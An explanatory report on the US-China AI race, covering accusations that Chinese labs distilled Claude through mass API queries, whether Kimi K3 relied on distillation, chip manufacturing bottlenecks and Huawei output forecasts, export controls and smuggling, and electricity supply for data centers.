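If a student model has a 1 percent chance of departing from its teacher's behavior at each step, the chance of at least one departure is about 10 percent over 10 steps, 63 percent over 100 and more than 99 percent over 500. After a departure, the student is in a situation that the teacher seldom encountered, so the teacher's examples don't cover it. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model practices from its own mistakes. Companies have also begun to hide the intermediate reasoning their models write before answering, which would be the most useful part to copy. A student can therefore come close to its teacher on tests with short answers and still fall well behind on tasks that take a day.

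Anthropic is less reassured. In its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, the company writes that distillation produced large gains in its own experiments on coding, reasoning and tasks where a model works independently. It gives no figures, so it is hard to tell whether those gains extend to long tasks. Taboga treats the question as open. The two positions are compatible if the student model starts by copying and then does its own reinforcement learning, although the second step requires chips.

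### The accusations of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent, including more than 13 million by MiniMax, more than 3.4 million by Moonshot and more than 150,000 by DeepSeek. The developers concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, and DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

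None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Taboga notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from details of their requests and, in some cases, from what other companies had seen. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and favors export controls.

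Anthropic's September report covers campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gives much larger numbers. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than 23 million to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in 14 days to DeepSeek.

These quantities of data are cheap by industry standards. If an exchange contains 5,000 output tokens, the February total would be 80 billion tokens, worth about $2 million at the $25 per million that Taboga lists for Claude Opus 4.8. Alibaba's later total would be worth about $19 million. Chan puts Alibaba's planned investment in AI at more than $53 billion over three years.

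Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that on April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require the government to name companies that extract American models' abilities and let the president block their property. In a memo the next day, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, blamed campaigns based mainly in China and promised to help American developers defend themselves. He also acknowledged in the memo that the copied models don't match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

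On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint warning that named six Chinese companies. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy. But Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese AI developer on its trade blacklist for distillation.

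Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when the US Commerce Department raised it in July, AsiaOne reports. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific. Later that month, according to Deutsche Welle's Chinese service, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of a double standard, said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened to retaliate against any sanctions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry responded to the September warning by calling the American claims "groundless and legally unsound."

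### How much of Kimi K3 came from Claude?

Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the test case because it performed so well. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and when it came out in mid-July it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests. Within a week, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built it with the help of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

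After a senior White House official accused Kimi of secretly learning from Anthropic, Moonshot's Randy Xia joked that the company must have set a world record by developing a leading model in 15 days, since Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15 (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute also thought two weeks was too short to collect the data, train a model and release it (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

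The dates make it very unlikely that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable, but they don't show that Moonshot did without Claude. Anthropic describes the campaigns in its September report as aimed at its Opus models, which had been available for longer, and it had already reported millions of exchanges by Moonshot in February. The joke also assumes that Moonshot would have had to distill the whole model. Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect told MarketWatch in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that distillation is only a small part of the training process. Brand meant this as reassurance, but it also makes a late addition of Fable's answers somewhat less absurd.

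The models themselves provide little direct evidence of distillation. Users noticed in January that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, MarketWatch reports. This suggests that its training data included Claude's output, but such output is all over the web, so Moonshot need not have collected it deliberately. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation and to K3's technical innovations. One of these is a form of attention (the mechanism that relates the words in a text to one another) that needs less memory for long documents.

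An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan told Congress that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent" and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks distillation matters less as Chinese models approach the frontier and training shifts to reinforcement learning. Just Security, which favors sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't show how important distillation is to any particular laboratory. The September figures don't change this, because they count exchanges and don't measure how much the resulting models improved.

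Recent delays are better evidence, because they show what happens when distillers can collect less data. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 percent in early results. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), published by The Business Times in November, relayed a Reuters report that Z.AI, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, had fallen behind with its next large model, GLM-5.5. One unnamed source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

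This suggests distillation was saving Z.AI meaningful time. But that inference rests on one anonymous source, and large models are often late. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and says a new design lets it match models about three times its size. Overall, the evidence indicates that distillation has been a real help to several Chinese developers, probably saving them months on particular skills. It doesn't support the claim that they couldn't build strong models without it.

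### Chips into data, and data into chips

A developer with plenty of chips can generate a lot of its own data, but chips are a poor substitute for information that only certain people have. A laboratory can buy some of that information from experts, though a platform that already has the users gets it more cheaply.

Better data also reduces the number of chips needed. Examples include Patel and Han's twelvefold gain from improved web text and the sixfold gain from mixing in rewritten pages. Ardalani and colleagues report an even larger effect from deleting exact duplicates. This shrank their web collection by only 17 percent, but their fitted curves imply that it cut the compute needed to reach a given loss a hundredfold. Those curves extend well beyond the models they trained. Laboratories have also removed duplicates for years, so few can still gain much from it.

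Savings of this kind narrow a gap only until the leader makes them too. Suppose a laboratory has a tenth of its rival's compute and finds text that makes training six times as efficient. It can then train as if it had 60 percent of the rival's compute. If the rival starts using similar text, the figure drops back to 10 percent.

Distillation works differently because the teacher's owner has already paid for the chips that made the teacher. Anthropic argues that export controls limit distillation too, because a rival still needs advanced chips to extract abilities at scale. That is doubtful for the copying itself. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens each, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on all of them once would take about 4.5 × 10²³ operations, less than 0.5% of a 10²⁶-operation run. The argument is stronger for the rest of the work, because the developer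 also needs a good pretrained model to start from, trial runs to find which answers help, and reinforcement learning to make the student reliable on long tasks.

Distilled data can also reduce the number of chips needed after training. A small student that has learned one skill from a large teacher takes much less compute to run, which is why Chinese government guidance encourages distillation for use in factories. But every answer still takes some compute. Taboga reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of K3's release because it couldn't serve them all.

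Moonshot still appears to depend on compute, even though it has been accused of heavy distillation. On November 19 the United States began requiring licenses for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centers abroad. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, it expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more.

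## Who can make AI chips, and how many?

Moonshot rents computing power abroad because American rules keep the best chips out of China and Chinese factories can't yet make enough good ones. Those factories lack machines and parts that only a few companies supply, and even a very rich country would need years to develop substitutes.

### From design to software

An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package. The logic dies do the calculations, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data, and a thin layer of silicon underneath connects the two through thousands of tiny wires.

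Engineers at a company such as Nvidia lay out the circuits with specialized design software. In a step called lithography, a factory (a fab) then uses light to print the pattern onto a silicon disc (a wafer). The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. A fab with older machines can still make fairly fine patterns by printing a layer in several passes, but this is slower, costs more and leaves more room for error. Memory companies separately make HBM by stacking memory dies, and a packaging plant joins it to the logic chip. Programmers then need software that spreads work across many chips without leaving them idle.

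*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, found that the United States and its partners lead at nearly every step.

| Step | Who leads | Where China stands |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others design their own chips |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Unlikely to match ASML's best machines before 2030 |
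| Logic fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 90 percent of the most advanced chips | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), about 85 percent; Micron (United States), about 15 percent | CXMT is only starting to produce it in quantity |
| Packaging | TSMC | A relative strength, after decades of packaging ordinary chips |
| Software | Nvidia's CUDA | Huawei's CANN is years behind |

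Capacity grows slowly at the hardest steps. A new advanced fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. TSMC has sold all its capacity for its newest generation of chips through 2028. One of its planned fabs in Arizona is also fully booked, although construction hasn't started.

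The manufacturers could have started expanding earlier. TSMC and the main memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had come out. They had just lost money by building too much after the pandemic, and earlier gluts had reduced the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three. These companies have good reason to doubt any boom, so their output lags demand by years.

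### The scarcest part sets the total

A finished chip needs every one of its parts, so the part in shortest supply determines how many chips a company can make:

chips = the smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM ÷ HBM per chip) and (packaging capacity)

A company with enough logic dies for 2 million chips, packaging for 1.5 million and memory for 240,000 can finish only 240,000 chips. Doubling its output of logic dies would not increase that number.

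The scarcest input has changed over time, even for American companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the chip components that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use. Packaging limited their production in late 2024 and early 2025, when they used nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the limit. By the second half of 2025, the four companies were using almost all the world's high-bandwidth memory, which made up about two-thirds of their spending on chip components.

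Logic dies were easier to get, because the four used only about 11 percent of the most advanced wafers and could outbid phone makers for more. That extra supply is running out. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce. Electricity was the more common limit on the growth of AI computing in 2024 and 2025, but CNAS expects logic and memory production to limit it through at least the end of 2026.

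### Huawei in 2026

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips, and memory limits its output far more than the supply of logic dies does. Goujon and colleagues calculate that China's fabs could make enough logic dies for about 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2027 even if most of the dies were faulty, and for more than 6 million in the best case. But Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026.

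Huawei will make many more than that by using other memory. It stockpiled foreign HBM before American restrictions took effect, and Epoch AI thinks it also gets some from smugglers. It designed the Ascend 950PR, a version of its newest chip, to work with slower memory, probably similar to the kind in phones. That version suits the first stage of inference, when the model reads a request, because this stage depends less on fast memory than writing the answer does.

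Epoch AI converts these chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's speed by that of Nvidia's H100. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion simple (8-bit) operations a second and an Ascend 950 about 1,000 trillion, so an Ascend 950 counts as roughly half an H100. Epoch AI's total implies that the older Ascend 910C, which has much larger logic dies, counts as about 0.8 of an H100.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
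|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.38 million |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.34 million |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.12 million |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 0.04 million |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | **0.88 million** |

Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to about 23 million H100s. It makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is six to seven times as fast, so Huawei's chips provide less than 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, that share reaches only 6 percent.

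Comparing calculating speed alone could understate Huawei's position, because Huawei compares better on memory speed. The Ascend 950DT moves data half as fast as Nvidia's B300 at perhaps half the price. The comparison could also overstate Huawei's position, because its software wastes more of its chips' theoretical speed. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia.

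Broadcom, which helps Google make its own AI chips, is another American supplier besides Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of these chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than twice what Huawei will produce in the whole year.

### Why more factories are not enough

According to Rhodium Group, TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than the 7-nanometer generation is more than 11 times the 7-nanometer capacity of Huawei and SMIC. (Generation names no longer refer to a physical dimension, but a smaller number still means denser circuits.) The ratio somewhat overstates the gap in AI chips, because TSMC also makes chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers, while China uses its small capacity almost entirely for Huawei phones and AI chips.

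Large chips are especially hard to make on an immature process. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without one is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where A is the area of the die and D the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimeters, 70 percent of which work. With the same density of defects, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would work. Huawei reduced its logic dies from about 665 square millimeters in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. By the same formula, this would raise the share of working dies from about 18 to 35 percent, at the cost of a slower chip.

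Huawei plans to double the speed of its AI chips with each generation until 2028, but SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. Most of the improvement therefore has to come from putting more silicon into each package. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Huawei's main answer is to connect more chips. Its current system links 384 chips through a fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and Huawei's next system will link 8,192. This helps if the software can keep most communication between neighboring chips, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how well the largest systems work. It also plans to stack one logic die on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. A stack works only if both dies work. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from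 phone chips would work, but only about 1 percent of those made from 800-square-millimeter dies would. Huawei will gain experience with the method on phone chips first and expects to use it in AI chips in 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack logic dies in 2028, using a more advanced manufacturing process.

### The forecast to 2030

Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output will be only about 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. This isn't directly comparable with the 4 percent figure, because Epoch assumes that Huawei uses only Chinese HBM and so leaves out smuggled memory, the old stockpile and chips with slower memory. On that basis, Huawei's share is about half a percent in 2026 and doubles by 2028.

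Epoch AI splits the gap into two parts, how much more usable HBM Nvidia has and how much more calculating speed it gets from each gigabyte:

- In 2026, 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- In 2028, 11 × 9 ≈ 100

CXMT is expected to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, which would quickly improve China's memory supply. However, Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's, which cancels out most of that gain. Measured by memory speed, the 2028 gap is only about 32 to 1, and this measure is more relevant to companies that mainly want to answer users' requests.

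More smuggling would not close the gap. If Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still produce about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Assuming an optimistic expansion of Chinese memory production, Epoch AI estimates 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents for 2030, less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

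These forecasts depend on export controls staying in place and on the companies' published plans, which often change. Other Chinese designers will compete with Huawei for HBM, so Huawei's total could fall while China's rises. But the gap is so large that even fairly big errors in the forecasts wouldn't reverse the result for this decade.

### How much of the world's compute does China have?

Annual production doesn't measure how much compute a country can use, since companies also buy, smuggle and rent chips. The newest estimate by country, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, draws on customs records and puts 72 percent of the AI compute shipped since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made there. Other estimates for China range from 5 to 15 percent.

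| What the estimate counts | China's share | Why it differs |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute that ended up in each country, 2022 to 2026 | About 10% | Counts chips by location, whoever owns them |
| Leading AI chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Leaves out smuggled chips and Chinese designers other than Huawei |
| Capacity of large AI computing clusters, April 2025 | 15% | Covers only clusters that researchers could identify |

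The 5 percent figure for ownership comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Goujon and colleagues cite the 10 percent figure for clusters. Smuggling explains part of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips equals about 3 percent of the world's stock, which would bring the ownership figure to about 8 percent. Customs records can reveal illegally shipped chips, because the importing country may record a shipment that the exporter hid. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

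None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an online post, puts the possible amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. China's own stock, including smuggled chips, was about 2 million at the end of 2025, so renting could have added anywhere from a third of that amount to several times as much. The upper figure is the most that could have been available and is probably much too high, but nobody outside the cloud companies knows the real number.

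China's clusters are also hard to count. Researchers can verify only some of them, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese systems as lower bounds. Epoch AI estimates that one system researchers have studied, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### What the United States restricts

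American controls cover finished chips, HBM and the machines that make chips. They keep ASML's most advanced lithography equipment out of China, and they closed the Chinese HBM market to Samsung and others at the start of 2025. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, the month before.

The United States loosened its rules on selling finished chips to China in 2026. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications to sell chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of expecting to refuse them. Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of those to American customers. Sellers must also certify that Chinese orders won't delay American ones or take factory capacity from them, and an independent American laboratory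 must test the chips.

An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and about twice as fast as an Ascend 950. A million of them would give Chinese companies more computing power than Huawei will produce in 2026. Nvidia has sold few to China. CNAS reports that uncertainty over the rules held up sales in March, and Nvidia moved the factory capacity to newer chips that American companies had already ordered. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the company had stopped selling AI chips to China altogether by November 18. Beijing had also discouraged purchases. China restricted imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, when Washington again allowed its sale in July 2025.

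The rules on Chinese companies outside China tightened over the same period. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that on May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a license wherever it operates. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip could still easily get around the rules by renting time on somebody else's chip in another country.

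Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under a rule in force since November 19, advanced chips need a license if they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses, with an exception for American companies, because officials think chips sent there are more likely to reach China. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to get a license, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

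It is too early to tell how much difference the rule will make. A cloud company has to find out who ultimately owns its customers, and a Chinese developer can hide behind an intermediary. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had argued that Washington could not enforce its existing policies without some requirement that cloud companies identify their customers.

### How chips get through

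Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of all the AI compute in the country. At the upper end, China would have obtained more compute from smugglers than from legal imports and its own factories combined.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. First, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total for false claims and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. Second, it estimated how many dealers sold smuggled chips inside China and how many chips each dealer sold, which gave 700,000.

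The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's best guess is a quarter, based partly on how often the authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The two largest cases also account for most of the alleged total, and both are unresolved. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that passed much of it on to China, but they explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million of it arrived there. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. It is unclear whether the other 50,000 are in China.

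Companies can also evade the controls further up the supply chain. According to Epoch AI, Huawei obtained about $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers from TSMC through another company in 2024 and used TSMC's dies in its best chip the following year. Huawei's recent output therefore overstates what China can make by itself.

### Do the controls help China's own industry?

Critics argue that export controls create the competitor they are meant to prevent. A Chinese company that can buy the best foreign products has little reason to help a weak local supplier improve. Once it can't buy them, the local supplier gains customers, money and experience.

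Several trends fit this argument. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In 2025, Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips and overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of new AI computing power. Goujon and colleagues found that sales by China's five largest makers of chip equipment grew at about 36 percent a year over seven quarters from mid-2024, while the five largest foreign suppliers' sales in China shrank by about 3 percent a year. The memory company YMTC turned to Chinese suppliers for more than half of its tools after the United States restricted it in 2022, and it still became one of the world's largest producers of storage chips.

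Software could improve in the same way. Nvidia's CUDA became good partly because leading AI companies kept finding faults in it. Chinese developers who must use Ascend chips will find the faults in CANN, and Huawei can fix them. This is a kind of data flywheel, but it relies on the experience of a few expert customers instead of millions of users.

The sales figures are weaker evidence than they look. Foreign toolmakers' sales had surged in 2023 and early 2024, so some decline was likely anyway, and these companies still have about three-quarters of the Chinese market. China was also building up its own memory industry well before the 2022 controls. Naura, the first Chinese toolmaker to match the scale of foreign suppliers in China, makes tools for nearly every chipmaking step except lithography, the step that holds SMIC back most. YMTC could adapt because its storage chips depend less on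 advanced lithography than AI chips do.

The argument also works differently for chips and for machines. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so it would probably sell every one it makes even if Nvidia could sell freely. Selling more Nvidia chips to China would therefore do little to reduce Huawei's output now, but it would give Chinese laboratories more compute and could slow the improvement of CANN. Controls on machines and HBM limit Huawei's output, but they also give Chinese suppliers of those products a protected market.

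Leaders of Chinese laboratories regard the chip shortage as a serious handicap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's gap with the United States is mainly in compute. He said the largest American models use 800 billion parameters for each token, while Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions. CNAS argues that any chip sold to China uses manufacturing capacity that American companies need, though this applies only while chips are scarce.

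The controls have probably slowed China for the rest of this decade while giving its suppliers a stronger reason to catch up after that. Nobody can observe how fast those suppliers would have grown without the controls, so any estimate of the second effect is a guess.

### A lead that depends on allies

The United States couldn't produce this much compute alone either. Rhodium Group scores countries from 0 to 4 on their share of the world's supply of chipmaking equipment, materials and fabrication. The United States scores 0.7 and China 0.6, while US partners together score 2.5. The score leaves out chip design, where American companies are strongest. But Nvidia needs TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC needs machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

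American controls on machines therefore work only if the Dutch and Japanese governments cooperate. The MATCH Act, a bill that Congress may add to the annual defense budget law, would force both governments to stop their companies from servicing restricted machines already in Chinese fabs. Without maintenance, those machines would gradually fail. China could respond by withholding raw materials that toolmakers need.

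A war or blockade around Taiwan would cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the American one, counting all chips, including those in cars and appliances. But in AI, the United States would lose TSMC, which makes nearly all its best chips, while China already has to manage mostly without it. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona and plans to invest $165 billion there, including five more fabs, but most of its advanced production will stay in Taiwan for years.

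## Does cheap and plentiful electricity decide who leads?

AI chips need electricity wherever they are made, and China generates far more of it than the United States. Yew and Wen (2026), in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*, report that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times the American total. China plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, more than the European Union has today. How much AI this power can support depends on the chips that use it and on whether the grid can deliver it at all hours.

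### From power station to calculation

Three things determine how fast a data center can calculate:

computing speed = power supplied × share that reaches the AI chips × calculations per unit of energy

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips use about 40 percent of a large data center's peak power. Other processors, storage and network equipment use roughly 30 percent, and cooling and electrical losses take the rest. A company therefore has to secure about 2.5 watts for every watt its AI chips draw. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a site needs about 1,750 watts for each one, and a gigawatt (a billion watts) can run about 570,000 of them.

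The third factor, the energy efficiency of AI hardware, improves by about 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A company that replaces two-year-old chips with new ones can do about twice as much calculation with the same grid connection.

AI data centers run day and night, so they need firm supply, the power a grid can count on at any hour. Installed capacity is the most that a country's plants could produce at once. China wants two-thirds of its new capacity to be renewable. If those 1,000 gigawatts averaged a fifth of their maximum output, they would supply about 200 gigawatts. Solar farms produce nothing at night, so they would need batteries or other plants to back them up.

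China also keeps a large reserve of generating capacity. In Fortune (2025), the energy analyst David Fishman said that China's capacity had always exceeded its needs by at least 80 to 100 percent, while American regional grids typically keep about 15 percent spare. China's reserve did not prevent a series of power shortages in 2021 and 2022, because coal plants and dams count toward capacity even when they have no coal or water.

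### Rhodium Group's calculation

Goujon and colleagues estimated how much firm power each country could offer data centers in 2030. They counted existing and new plants that could together provide steady power, subtracted the growth in other customers' demand, and kept only supply that costs $80 per megawatt-hour or less. They also accounted for current waiting lists for transformers and gas turbines.

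On this basis, China could power 280 gigawatts of data centers, more than twice the American figure. Much of the spare power would come from coal, since China has recently added about 100 gigawatts of coal capacity a year and most of its coal plants run well under half the time.

Chinese chips do less computing per unit of energy. Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910C chips uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same amount of computing. If that ratio holds until 2030, China's 280 gigawatts would do as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of data centers with American hardware. Goujon and colleagues conclude that this would still be enough to match the United States.

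The result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Calculation | Equivalent in US hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group's case | 280 ÷ 2.5 | 112 GW |
| Chinese chips close half the efficiency gap | 280 ÷ 1.75 | 160 GW |
| American chips improve by 40 percent a year and Chinese chips by 25 percent, for four years | 280 ÷ 3.93 | 71 GW |
| A quarter of the power runs American chips | 70 + 210 ÷ 2.5 | 154 GW |
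| Only half the spare power is available | 140 ÷ 2.5 | 56 GW |

In the Epoch AI guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) calculates that American AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if current trends continue. China would have enough power to match that as long as its chips used no more than 2.8 times as much energy as American chips for the same work. It would fall short if American chips kept improving faster than Chinese ones. However, the 2.5 ratio for Huawei's chips ignores memory speed, on which they compare better.

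The $80 limit matters less than it seems, because AI companies can afford to pay more for power. A higher limit would probably add more to the American total than to the Chinese one, since China already has more power than it can use. But it would not quickly shorten the wait for equipment.

### What holds up American projects

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but can't get it to them. Before a power plant or a large customer can join the grid, the operator simulates it at peak demand to find which lines and transformers need upgrading. Joining the queue for these studies costs little, so developers submit speculative requests, sometimes for the same project in several places. They have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests made since 2000, and each withdrawal can force the operator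 to redo its studies of the projects behind it. The median wait for a new power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

Data centers face a similar backlog. By October 2025, developers had requested 143.5 gigawatts from the main Texas grid, where total demand had never exceeded 85.9 gigawatts. Many of those projects will never be built, but the grid operator can't easily tell which.

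Equipment is also slow to arrive. Yew and Wen cite International Energy Agency estimates that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies and that waits for critical grid components have doubled in three years. According to The Information, transformers were so hard to get in 2025 that OpenAI almost considered assembling its own.

Gas turbines can supply a site directly, but they too have long waiting lists. GE Vernova was already taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*), and Siemens Energy had waits of three years or more (Penrod 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Many of these turbines will go to other countries or other kinds of customer.

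Voters have become another obstacle. On November 3, 2026, they decided 41 local measures on data centers in 10 states and sided against the industry in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Granville, Piqua and three other communities banned data centers outright, while Conneaut and three others banned those that use over 25 megawatts. By comparison, OpenAI's flagship site in Abilene, Texas, is designed for 1,200 megawatts.

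*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the rejections to anger over utility costs and pollution. The evidence on costs is mixed. Ostrovsky notes that states with many data centers often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But a market monitor found that data centers caused up to a quarter of the 76 percent rise in wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in the year to early 2026.

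A developer can usually get around a town's ban by building elsewhere, so state policy matters more. Texas is the most important case. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end data centers' state tax exemption, which may soon cost $3.3 billion.

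The research firm Orennia estimates that the midterms put 191 gigawatts of planned capacity at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*), though many of those plans would have failed anyway. Siemens Energy's executives don't expect the elections to slow turbine orders from data centers (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*), but they have an obvious interest in reassuring investors.

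### The argument over the "electron gap"

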